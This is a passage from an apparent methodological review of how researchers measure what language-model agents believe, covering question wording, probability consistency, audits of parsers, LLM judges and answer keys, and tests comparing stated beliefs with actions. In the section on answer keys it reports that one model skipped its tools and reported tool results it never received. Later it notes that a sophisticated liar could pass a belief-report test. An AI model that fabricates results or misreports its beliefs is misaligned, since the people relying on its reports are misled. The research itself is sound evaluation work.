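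PANS is a syndrome of abrupt psychiatric symptoms in children, and PANDAS is the form associated with streptococcal infection. The paediatrician answered questions in three formats in the same clinical scenario. The first asks whether an infection triggered the illness and offers the answers "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes". The second asks for the ten most likely diagnoses before any question about the agent's stance. The third asks for the top diagnosis and then for the agent's stance on it.

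| Consultation | Stance only | Diagnoses first | Top diagnosis, then stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sceptical | viral pharyngitis | sceptical |
| 2 | sceptical | PANS | sceptical |
| 3 | sceptical | PANS | sceptical |
| 10 | sceptical | PANDAS | sceptical |
| 15 | neutral | PANDAS | believes |

At the tenth consultation, the agent doubted in two formats that an infection was responsible, but in the third it named an infection-related disorder. The answers in the earlier rows conflict less, because a diagnosis of PANS doesn't require an infectious cause. Moore and colleagues attribute the change to the word "diagnoses", which seemed to make the model stop playing a cautious paediatrician and reason like a detective. They call this "Sherlock mode" and treat the answer as the model's internal diagnosis, as opposed to what the model will report in character.

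The results don't show that the out-of-role answer is the more genuine one. A model that stops playing a paediatrician may be playing another role, such as a brilliant diagnostician. The formats also differ in more than role, and writing out ten candidates may lead the model to consider a disorder it hadn't thought of before. Asking for the same list both in and out of role would separate the effect of the role from the effect of writing a list.

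The software stores each response and returns it whenever the same prompt recurs. A replay therefore reproduces the table exactly, but it draws no new samples, so it doesn't show how much the answers would vary.

### Eighteen substitutes for "believe"

Changing one verb can also have a large effect. Nguyen and Salim also tested 18 ways for a user to express a belief. Each item repeats the expression, as in "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", so the right answer is always "yes". Ten models each answered 18,000 items, 1,000 for each expression.

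The measure was accuracy when X was true minus accuracy when X was false. It ranged from about 50 points with "vaguely remember" to −14.7 with "seriously doubt". "Am certain" gave 49, and "believe", the only verb in the earlier research, gave 28. Using "am certain" instead of "believe" would have made the weakness look much more serious, and using "seriously doubt" would have reversed the result, with higher accuracy when X was false.

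Changing the user's stated confidence could have a similar effect. When users said they were 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time and usually more than 90%. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true statements changed by less than 5 points.

Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that models check the claim instead of reporting the user's belief. They also tested this by reducing the attention a model paid to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the belief question rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, while accuracy on "Is it true that X?" fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%. If the model had just become more likely to say "yes", it would have done much worse on the second question when X was false. In Qwen 3.5 9B, accuracy on the belief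 question rose by less than one percentage point, and the other eight models showed small, mixed or no effects.

This study concerns a user's beliefs, so its figures don't measure how an agent reports on its environment. But an experimenter can easily apply the same method to that question by asking an agent what it "thinks", "believes" or "is certain" is in the box, and reporting the spread of the results along with the average.

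### Subtracting the question's own pull

Response bias came up earlier in research that gave language models questionnaires written for people. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) recount a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that changes in wording and format can greatly alter a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. In the same year, Tjuatja and colleagues found that models react differently from people when researchers reword survey items to invite agreement. Experimenters therefore have to measure each model's bias rather than borrow a correction from human surveys.

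Many recent experiments don't ask the same question in different words. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) simulate 48 agents that repeatedly judge statements about the uses of drugs after hearing what their neighbours think. The options are always 1 for "correct", 2 for "incorrect" and 3 for "neither", in that order. The researchers take the probabilities that the model will write "1" or "2" next as its degrees of belief, and count the remaining probability as "neither".

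A model that tended to write "1" regardless of the statement would appear to find most statements correct, and a group of such agents would appear to agree with each other. A model that tended to begin with a word instead of a number would appear undecided. Savcisens and colleagues shuffled the summaries of the neighbours' views but not the answer options, and acknowledge that they did not test other orders. This matters most for their comparison of groups that share one model with groups that mix 15 models, because the models in a mixed group may differ in how they tend to answer as well as in what they believe.

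*Seeing Isn't Believing* tries to remove such a bias by arithmetic. The researchers read the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, before it converts them to probabilities. For a history $h$ and a question $q$, they calculate

$$s(h,q)=\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q)-\ell_{\text{no}}(h,q).$$

They then ask the same question with an empty history $h_\emptyset$ to measure how much the question itself biases the answer, $b(q)=s(h_\emptyset,q)$. They subtract this bias to get the corrected belief, $\beta(h,q)=s(h,q)-b(q)$.

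Suppose an agent is asked "Is the key currently in the box?" With no history, the model scores "yes" 2.0 higher than "no". After reading the history, it scores "yes" only 0.5 higher. It would still answer "yes", but the corrected value is $0.5-2.0=-1.5$, which counts as "no" because the history moved the model toward "no".

The correction treats any leaning the model shows without a history as bias, but some of it may be sensible background knowledge. Asked whether the milk is in the fridge, a model may lean towards "yes" because milk usually is. If the history then gives a weak hint that someone took the milk out, the agent may still think it is probably in the fridge, yet the corrected value will be negative. The corrected value measures how far the history moved the answer, which is not always the same as what the agent believes after reading the history.

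Researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent in a simulated household ignored what it had just observed, for example by seeing a knife and then going to look for one. They probed each agent before its action, after the action but before the result, and after the result. On average, the corrected belief score started near zero, became strongly wrong after the action, and recovered only slightly when the agent saw the result. They call this belief inertia.

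The correction subtracts the same $b(q)$ at every stage, so it cancels out of the changes between stages. But a different $b(q)$ would move the boundary between right and wrong, so the claim that the final belief was still wrong depends on the correction. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the corrected beliefs became right and the agents completed more tasks. This result works as a told-state control and supports the position of the boundary, because it shows that the probe can register a correct belief when the agent has plainly received the fact.

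The researchers also compared the probe's answers with the agent's next written thought. In 100 sampled cases, the probe answered "no" in 96.0% of those where the next thought implied "no", and "yes" in 92.0% of those where it implied "yes". A probe that always gave the same answer would have matched every case in one group and none in the other, so response bias alone can't explain the agreement. The agreement also makes it less likely that the question itself made the agent notice something. If it had, the probe would often have been right just before the agent wrote a mistaken thought.

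The check can't establish much beyond that. The same model produced both the answer and the thought from the same observation, so a misreading of the history would affect both. Someone also had to decide what each thought implied about the object, and the paper doesn't describe how. The check doesn't compare the corrected answers with the uncorrected ones, so it doesn't show that the subtraction helps. Most importantly, it shows that the probe predicts what the agent will write next, but not whether the written thought reflects what guides the agent's choices.

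### When "true" and "false" add up to more than one

A complement pair can reveal how a question itself influences the agent's answer, without removing the agent's history. The experimenter asks for the probability of a claim and, in a separate call, for the probability of its opposite. If exactly one of the two must be true, the answers should add up to one.

Suppose an agent answers 0.7 when asked how likely "the upload succeeded" is to be true, and 0.5 when asked how likely the same sentence is to be false. The answers sum to 1.2 instead of 1. The second answer implies a probability of $1-0.5=0.5$ that the upload succeeded, so the agent seems fairly confident under one wording and undecided under the other. An experimenter who counts any probability above 0.6 as a belief will record a belief with the first question but not with the second.

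Imel and Qi ran this test on simulations of opinion, in which each agent sees its own previous probability for a claim and those of its neighbours, and then reports a new one. To create a true complement, they had to transform all these numbers together. In one version, the claim is that a token is red, the agent's own probability is 0.25 and its four neighbours report 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In the other, the claim is that the token is blue, the agent starts at 0.75 and the neighbours report 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Both contain the same information, so the reports $q_0$ and $q_1$ should satisfy

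$$\delta=q_0+q_1-1=0.$$

They tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. For 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen's pairs added up to 1.18 on average. For 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the average was 1.19, but this understates the errors because sums above and below 1 partly cancel. Among the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the average sum was 1.02, close to the ideal of 1, yet the typical pair was off by 0.29. Experimenters should therefore take the absolute difference from 1 for each pair before averaging.

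To rule out ambiguous negations, the researchers wrote 24 more worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. All three models failed there too, though not on every item. When a record of the outcome was visible, Qwen was exactly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs and Llama on 210. Across models and conditions, the average discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase, so a probe can pass a paraphrase test and still fail this consistency test.

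Trouble with the word "not" can't be the main cause, because most of the pairs used two positive descriptions, such as "red" and "blue". Replacing "blue" with "not red" made the discrepancy larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma. A fixed pull towards whichever claim the model saw wasn't the cause either, because restoring a source to the Qwen simulation states lowered the average sum from 1.18 to 0.89. If the pull on a question can change direction with the context, subtracting a value measured with an empty history won't reliably remove it.

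Averaging 80 samples of each answer did not remove the inconsistency either. Averaging can reduce the discrepancy between answers. For example, if both questions get 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time, the averages add up to exactly one, although individual pairs miss that total by 0.3 on average. Reminding the models that the two probabilities must add up to one made Gemma more consistent. The reminder had no effect on Llama when evidence was visible, and it made Qwen less consistent by about 0.1 when evidence was not visible.

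### How an inconsistency enters later steps

In these simulations, each answer becomes part of the next question, so a wording effect can persist or grow. For example, a hypothetical agent might start at 0.5 and add 0.1 each round to the probability of whichever claim it sees. If it sees "the upload succeeded", it reports 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If it sees "the upload failed", it reports the same numbers, which imply that the upload succeeded with probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The gap between the two probabilities of success grows from 0.2 in the first round to 0.6 in the third.

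The gap between the versions doesn't always keep growing. If the agent instead reports half its previous value plus 0.3, its answer rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and then 0.575, but never passes 0.6. The gap starts at 0.1 and levels off at 0.2.

Imel and Qi found both patterns. They ran pairs of eight-agent groups for five rounds, giving the two groups in each pair equivalent starting points and opposite claims. With evidence visible, the gap between Qwen's two groups stayed at about 0.23 to 0.28, while the gaps for Llama and Gemma grew. A simple program that averaged its value with its neighbours' kept the two groups equivalent, so the simulator wasn't causing the divergence.

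Varying other parts of a simulation won't expose this fault, because a result can look stable across many settings that all share it. In a larger experiment with 124,416 updates, the researchers varied the order in which agents updated and which agents received evidence. They found no clear interaction between the two, but every run used the same wording of its claim.

One repair is to ask both questions and average the implied probabilities:

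$$R=\frac{q_0+(1-q_1)}{2}.$$

In the upload example, averaging gives $(0.7+0.5)/2=0.6$. If the upload succeeded, the Brier penalties for the two original answers are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, and the penalty for the averaged answer is 0.16. This improvement of $\delta^2/4$, here 0.01, is the same whichever outcome is true. Averaging guarantees a penalty no higher than the average for the two wordings, but the better wording may still have a lower one, as the first does here if the upload succeeded.

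The guarantee applies to a single pair. Once the repaired answers feed back into a simulation, later questions change too, so Imel and Qi had to measure the outcome. These are the Brier penalties after five rounds with evidence visible:

| Model | Original claim | Opposite claim | Average of the two | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
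| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.116 |

The repair beat the average for all three models, but it beat the better wording only for Gemma. It also needs two model calls per answer, and it guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since an agent that always says 0.5 is perfectly consistent. If a belief probe's answers are not fed back into the run, the guarantee for a single pair applies to every answer.

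## Audits of parsers, judges and answer keys

An agent can understand a question, answer it correctly and still be counted as holding a false belief, because the parser or LLM judge may misread the reply or the answer key may be wrong. Rewording the question can't fix these scoring errors. To find them, experimenters need an audit, in which someone re-marks a sample of replies by a more reliable method and counts the disagreements with the original marks.

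### Strict and loose parsers

Suppose an agent has seen the key move and replies, "I put it in the red box, but it is in the blue box now." A strict parser that accepts only the word "red" or "blue" rejects this reply. A loose parser that takes the first colour it finds returns "red", so the experimenter records a false belief that the agent doesn't hold. Taking the last colour works here but fails on "It's in the blue box, no longer in the red one." Rejected replies are easy to count, but misread replies are harder to detect because they are recorded as ordinary answers.

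*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three parsing rules on the same set of replies to maths problems. A strict rule that read the number after a final-answer marker scored 1,159 replies as correct. A rule that took the last number in the reply scored 1,192 as correct, because some replies continued after the marker or gave their final value later. A looser set of patterns scored only 720 as correct, because it also picked up numbers from the middle of calculations. The 472-answer gap between the last two rules came entirely from the parser.

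Parsing failures also differ between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a pattern-matching parser failed on 25.2% of replies from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but only 7.4% from the 70-billion version. If an experimenter counts failures as wrong answers, part of the larger model's lead may be due to formatting. In *ABCD* (2026), the first parsing rule worked on over 95% of replies from most models but only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, which often left out spaces. When every rule fails, the *ABCD* program picks an answer at random. In a yes–no belief probe, that would turn about half the unreadable replies into errors.

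When one prompt asks several questions, answers can also be matched to the wrong entries in the key. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistic puzzles, matches answers by position, so one missing line can spoil the marks for all the lines after it. Light clean-up of the replies raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1, but left runs that already had the right format unchanged. Parsers can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read a German reply of "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1.

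A reasonable compromise is to parse strictly first and send only the rejected replies to a looser second stage or to a person. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) parses in stages like these and gives unreadable replies their own label, but then counts them as incorrect. A belief probe should keep unreadable replies separate from incorrect answers, because they are not evidence of a false belief. The strict grid-world parser does this by marking them invalid.

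### Judges and hedged answers

An LLM judge can interpret replies that a parser can't, but it has trouble with hedges. "Probably still the red box, though I left before the end" could count as "red", as a mixed answer or as "unknown". People also find such cases hard. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) has a judge decide whether a model under pressure held its position, partly gave way or capitulated. Most disagreements between the judge and human labellers concerned the "partly" label. Two people labelled 30 replies, and their agreement on a simpler two-way split was 0.395 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with people on the same replies was 0.405 to 0.469. Because a better judge can't solve this problem, the experimenter has to decide in advance how to treat words like "probably", or ask for a probability instead.

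A judge can also share the agent's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In a known-state environment, it is therefore safer if the judge reports only what the reply claims and a program compares that claim with the simulator's record.

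### An answer key that contradicts the task

Reference answers can cause more scoring errors than misread replies. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined agents that use simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The stored reference answers were mostly descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a judge could not tell whether the temperature in an agent's report was right. Gurram replaced them with a structured validator, a program that checks which tools the agent called, the values it used, any resulting changes, and whether the figures in its answer match what the correct calls return.

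To compare the marking methods, Gurram ran the same tasks with and without one planted error. In the planted-error runs, the software replaced one value in the agent's first tool call, for example changing London to Manchester, and returned the result for the wrong city. These are the error rates for 1,085 pairs of runs:

| Marking method | Without planted error | With planted error | Change (points) |
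|---|---|---|---|
| Structured validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Majority of three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Matching words in the reference | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The judges missed most of the effect mainly because they marked most answers wrong in both conditions. Word matching showed the effect in the wrong direction because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference. It also scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 63.4% on tasks without a planted error, where the validator scored it at 5.6%. The model ran no tools in 94% of those tasks and often reported results it had never received.

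The benchmark also stored a list of the correct tool calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 tasks (38%) this list contradicted the question. Often the program that generated the tasks had drawn a value, such as a product number, separately for the question and the list. Marking against the stored list would have lowered the measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. None of 20 changes to the rules for matching formats and marking answers changed the accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

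Human labels didn't reveal the problem, because the three people who labelled 100 runs saw the same uninformative references as the judges. All three agreed on 91 runs, yet the validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. The tools' outputs supported the validator in 16 of these 18 cases and the labellers in none. This comparison isn't fully independent, since the validator relies on the same outputs, but the simulator had reproduced all 10,396 logged observations exactly. In one of the two unclear cases, the task called for an event titled "All Hands" and the event was titled "All Hands Meeting". A key that lists only one acceptable title would count the other as an error.

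### Scoring the same answers again

Experimenters who save the original replies can improve the scoring without running the agents again. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did this twice and kept every version of the labels. (*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* describes the same experiment.) Three agents discussed a factual question with four participants who always gave wrong answers, while a verifier commented on the agents' answers either immediately or five rounds late. Itkin tested whether the delay made the agents' error rate swing more from round to round.

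The first scoring program compared each answer with a fixed list for its question and gave it one of the study's five labels, which range from a match with the reference to an invalid format. It left 51,670 stored agent states unresolved, but these contained only 3,604 different pairs of question and answer. A language model reviewed these pairs without seeing the delay or the point in the run. In a cautious first pass, it labelled 1,915 as matches and 662 as contradictions. In a second pass, it also accepted spelling variants and some unfinished answers whose main point was clear, which left 180 pairs unresolved.

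The two passes together classified 97.1% of the unresolved states, but this figure measures coverage, not accuracy. The reviewing model had already seen the study's overall results, and no independent person checked its labels. The model also didn't re-examine the answers the first program labelled as matches or contradictions, so any errors in those labels remain.

To see how much the unscored answers could matter, Itkin calculated the smallest and largest change in the swings that would result from filling them in as right or wrong. PsiloQA and TruthfulQA are the two sets of questions:

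| Scoring version | PsiloQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| First program only | −0.313 to 0.308 | −0.416 to 0.424 |
| After the first review | −0.220 to 0.221 | −0.184 to 0.179 |
| After the second review | −0.211 to 0.213 | −0.142 to 0.134 |

Rescoring narrowed the ranges, but they always included both increases and decreases, so the direction of the effect remained unsettled. Further review would hardly help, because 94.1% of the unscored answers in the rounds analysed are abstentions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. The choice of version did affect a secondary result. On TruthfulQA, the delay lowered the share of matching answers by 0.3 percentage points under the first review and raised it by 1.0 under the second, although neither change was clearly different from zero.

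### When all the errors point the same way

A high overall agreement rate can hide a biased grader. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had people check 200 marks from four automatic graders, about 50 from each. The checkers agreed with 195 (97.5%), which passed the study's 95% threshold. But all five disagreements were about the symbolic maths grader, which had marked right answers wrong because of how they were formatted. The agreement rate for that grader was only 90%.

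The grader marked five right answers wrong out of 50, which lowered the measured accuracy by 10 points. It made no errors in the other direction, which would have partly offset these in the average. With a sample this small, the grader's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The audit found no errors on the factual questions, so comparing factual and mathematical tasks would exaggerate the difficulty of the maths.

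An audit should therefore report the marking scheme's sensitivity, which is the share of false beliefs it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of true beliefs it correctly marks as true. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers (5%) express false beliefs, and the scheme has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It catches 95 of the 100 false beliefs and wrongly marks 380 of the 1,900 true ones as false. The experimenter records 475 false beliefs, or 23.75% of answers, and four out of five of them are marking errors.

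To reverse this calculation, let $t$ be the true false-belief rate, $m$ the recorded rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ the sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ the specificity. The recorded rate combines the false beliefs caught with the true beliefs wrongly marked:

$$m = t\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-t)(1-\mathrm{Sp}) = t(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1) + (1-\mathrm{Sp}).$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{m+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

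In the example, this is $(0.2375+0.80-1)/(0.95+0.80-1) = 0.0375/0.75 = 0.05$, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the audit.

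### When the correction fails

That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the experimenter estimates the specificity from 50 answers that express true beliefs. The scheme should clear about 40 of them, but it could easily clear 37 or 43. The corrected rate would be 12% with 43 cleared and −3%, which is impossible, with 37. The uncertainty grows as the denominator, $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, approaches zero. If the denominator is 0.1, a one-point error in the recorded rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

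The correction can also create a false effect if the marking is less accurate in one condition than in another. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the sensitivity is 95% in both conditions, but the specificity is 95% in the first and 80% in the second, perhaps because the second produces longer and more hedged replies. The recorded rates are 9.5% and 23.75%. If the experimenter audits only the first condition and uses its error rates for both, the corrected rates are 5% and 20.8%, which widens the false gap from about 14 points to about 16.

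*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which an LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers; the denominator in the error-rate correction was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's marks to adjust them, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

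Experimenters should therefore audit every condition and report the sensitivity and specificity for each. Similar figures across conditions are reassuring but don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well Mistral Large marked the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level.

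If the audited answers come from the same run and condition as the rest, the experimenter may not need the correction at all. These are approximate 95% margins for the earlier example of 2,000 answers, with 200 human labels:

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin around the 5% rate |
|---|---|
| Label a random sample and use it to correct the recorded rate | ±7.7 points |
| Label a random sample and count the false beliefs in it | ±3.0 points |
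| Label 100 answers marked false and 100 marked true, then weight the results | ±2.1 points |

For the last method, the experimenter expects to find that about 20% of the answers marked false and 0.3% of those marked true really express false beliefs. Weighting by the size of each group gives $0.2375 \times 0.20 + 0.7625 \times 0.003 \approx 0.05$. But these percentages depend on how common false beliefs are, so they don't apply to a condition with a different rate. If half of the agents in another condition held false beliefs, reusing them would give an estimate of about 12%, while the correction formula would give 50% as long as the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

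The correction is thus most useful when the experimenter can't label new answers and has good reason to expect stable error rates. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on votes for the better of two chatbot replies. They found that, for a given number of human labels, the labels alone gave less variable estimates than correcting any of the judges. By their formula, a judge that errs equally often in both directions must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to have an advantage, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case.

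### Drawing and labelling the sample

An experimenter should sample replies at random within groups defined by the condition and the recorded mark, with unreadable replies as a separate group, because a purely random sample may contain too few replies with a rare mark. *Beyond Social Pressure* uses this kind of design to choose 152 replies from different models and outcomes. Sampling the groups at different rates distorts sensitivity and specificity unless the experimenter weights the results. In the example with 100 answers from each group, the unweighted specificity would be about 55% instead of 80%.

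Small audits can also be too reassuring, since finding no errors in 50 replies is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. An audit is possible only if the original replies have been kept. Itkin couldn't determine how often an older number parser had failed because the archive didn't contain them.

The labellers should see the question and the reply, but not the condition, the automatic mark or the expected result. The experimenter can remove condition names and shuffle the replies across conditions, although a reply that mentions the blue box may still reveal that the key moved. Two people should label part of the sample independently, to measure how much the labels depend on the labeller.

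Separating what a reply means from whether it is true also helps auditors locate errors. The labeller records only the claim, such as "red", "blue" or "no answer", and a program compares it with the simulator's record. If the labeller and the parser or judge disagree about the claim, that points to an error in the parser or judge. If they agree on the claim but the mark is surprising, that points to an error in the answer key.

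### Agreement between judges

Having a second language model re-mark the answers is cheaper, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of answers will both be wrong on only 4% if their errors are independent. If they always make the same errors, they will agree perfectly and both be wrong on 20%.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the ten judges provide as much information as

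$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with specialized decision models and finds that the judges agree with one another more than with the human labels. The judges may read negation and scope too literally, but the study can't separate this from other possible causes, such as unstated conventions among the human raters. The second model's relabelling of 200 private answers in *Believed but Not Said* is therefore useful evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy.

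Gurram also had two OpenAI models judge whether agents had made up tool results. The two models agreed at a kappa of 0.92, but Gurram treats the judge-based rates as provisional until people have labelled the same runs. A judge's agreement with people also depends on its instructions. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with the same 100 human labels on whether answers were correct ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. People are usually better than model judges at deciding what a hedged sentence means, but the simulator's record should override both on facts about the environment, such as where a key is.

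## Comparing answers with actions, reasoning and activations

An agent may act on something other than what it answered, even when the experimenter has marked the answer correctly. In the constructed example, 180 of 200 agents answered "red" after seeing someone move the key to the blue box. If most of them had then walked to the blue box and taken the key, their behaviour would have shown that the question was faulty. Experimenters can therefore check a belief probe against an agent's actions, written reasoning and activations, but they need to interpret each of these before counting it for or against an answer.

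### Information that shows up only in the action

Yamin and colleagues turn the comparison with actions into a statistical test. They give a model a patient's details and ask how likely the patient is to have a certain condition. In a separate context, they give it the same details and have it diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers know whether each patient has the condition, but the model doesn't. If the stated probability is a complete report of what the model believes, the decision should carry no further information about the patient:

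$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E(\theta \mid x).$$

Here $a$ is the decision, and $P_E(\theta \mid x)$ is again the stated probability of the true state $\theta$ given the evidence $x$. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The reasoning is that evidence should affect the decision only through the belief, so a model that has the same belief about two patients should be equally likely to diagnose either, even if only one is ill.

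In this invented example, a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses the condition in 20 of them:

| | 20 diagnosed patients | 80 other patients | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete report | 6 ill (30%) | 24 ill (30%) | 30% |
| Incomplete report | 14 ill (70%) | 16 ill (20%) | 30% |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated in both rows. In the first row, knowing the model's diagnosis doesn't help an observer guess who is ill. In the second, the model's diagnoses identified many of the ill patients even though it stated the same probability for everyone, so the diagnoses reflected information that the stated probability left out.

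Yamin and colleagues measure how much is missing by predicting the patient's true state twice, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. In the second row of the example, the first prediction is 0.3 for every patient, with a mean squared error of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The second prediction is 0.7 for the diagnosed patients and 0.2 for the others, with an error of $0.2 \times 0.21 + 0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.17$. Knowing the decision therefore cuts the error by 19%.

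The researchers tested four models on 200 cases from each of four tasks, with five repetitions. Two tasks used real records, of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used cases from probability models of fever and crying in children, which a paediatric expert had constructed. The independence test failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. These are the average reductions in error from knowing the decision:

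| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the reports are imperfect but that those of the strongest models are missing little, which is true on average but not for every task. On heart disease, the reduction was 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas on fever it didn't exceed 5% for any model. Recalibrating the stated probabilities eliminated none of the failures, as the example would suggest, since its incomplete report was already calibrated.

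Independence isn't enough to validate a report. An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass, because its actions are unrelated to the truth. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with no shift over part of the range, and Llama's choices on the fever task shifted in the opposite direction.

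The researchers prove that an outsider can test only these two conditions without seeing the model's internals or making assumptions about its preferences. If an agent passes both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent that believes what it reports, but a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass.

An agent can also fail the test without concealing anything. For example, a model may round the beliefs it reports to the nearest tenth but diagnose a condition whenever its unrounded belief is above 0.7. It will report 0.7 for both a patient at 0.67 and another at 0.73 but diagnose only the second, so the diagnosis reveals a little more than the report. A larger gap can arise because the model reasons separately when asked and when deciding. If it arrives at 0.5 when asked and 0.8 when deciding, its decision will contain information that its report lacks,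 although both were honest. Averaging several reports for each case reduces this problem.

The test can also detect a badly worded question. Suppose the agents in both arms of the key experiment open the correct box in 95% of runs, whatever they answered. Among the runs in which the agent answered "red", the key is in the blue box about 95% of the time when the agent opens the blue box, and only about 5% of the time when it opens the red one. The action therefore predicts the key's location accurately, even though the answer reveals almost nothing about it. The experimenter has to pool the two arms to see this, because the key is always in the blue box in the second arm, which leaves no variation for the action to predict.

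### Right facts and wrong actions

Li and colleagues compare answers with actions one state at a time. They mainly study fast models that choose from a list of supplied options in a single pass and write no text, so there is no reasoning to inspect when a choice is wrong. For each state of a simulated household, game, customer-service case or coding task, they ask the model for the next action and, separately, for several facts, such as what the agent is carrying. The study covers 17 fast systems and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on 19,663 states. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate of the fast systems:

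| All probed facts right? | Action right? | Share of states | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 73.5% | that the model understood every relevant fact |
| yes | no | 15.3% | that the fault lies purely in the decision |
| no | yes | 7.6% | that the model guessed, or that the fact mattered |
| no | no | 3.6% | that the misread fact caused the wrong action |

Each row shows only whether the model got these questions and this action right. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system got every probed fact right. When these systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose a right action 62% to 70% of the time. Using actions to grade the answers, or answers to predict the actions, would therefore often give the wrong result.

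When an agent answers probes correctly but then acts wrongly, this suggests a fault in its decision-making only if the probes covered everything it needed to know for the decision. Suppose an agent needs a key, and the probes cover only its location and what it is carrying. The agent is in the kitchen with empty hands, and has seen the key in either the drawer or the cupboard. The correct answers are the same in both cases, but the right action depends on where it saw the key. If the agent answers both probes correctly and then looks in the wrong place, it may have lost track of the key, which neither probe covered.

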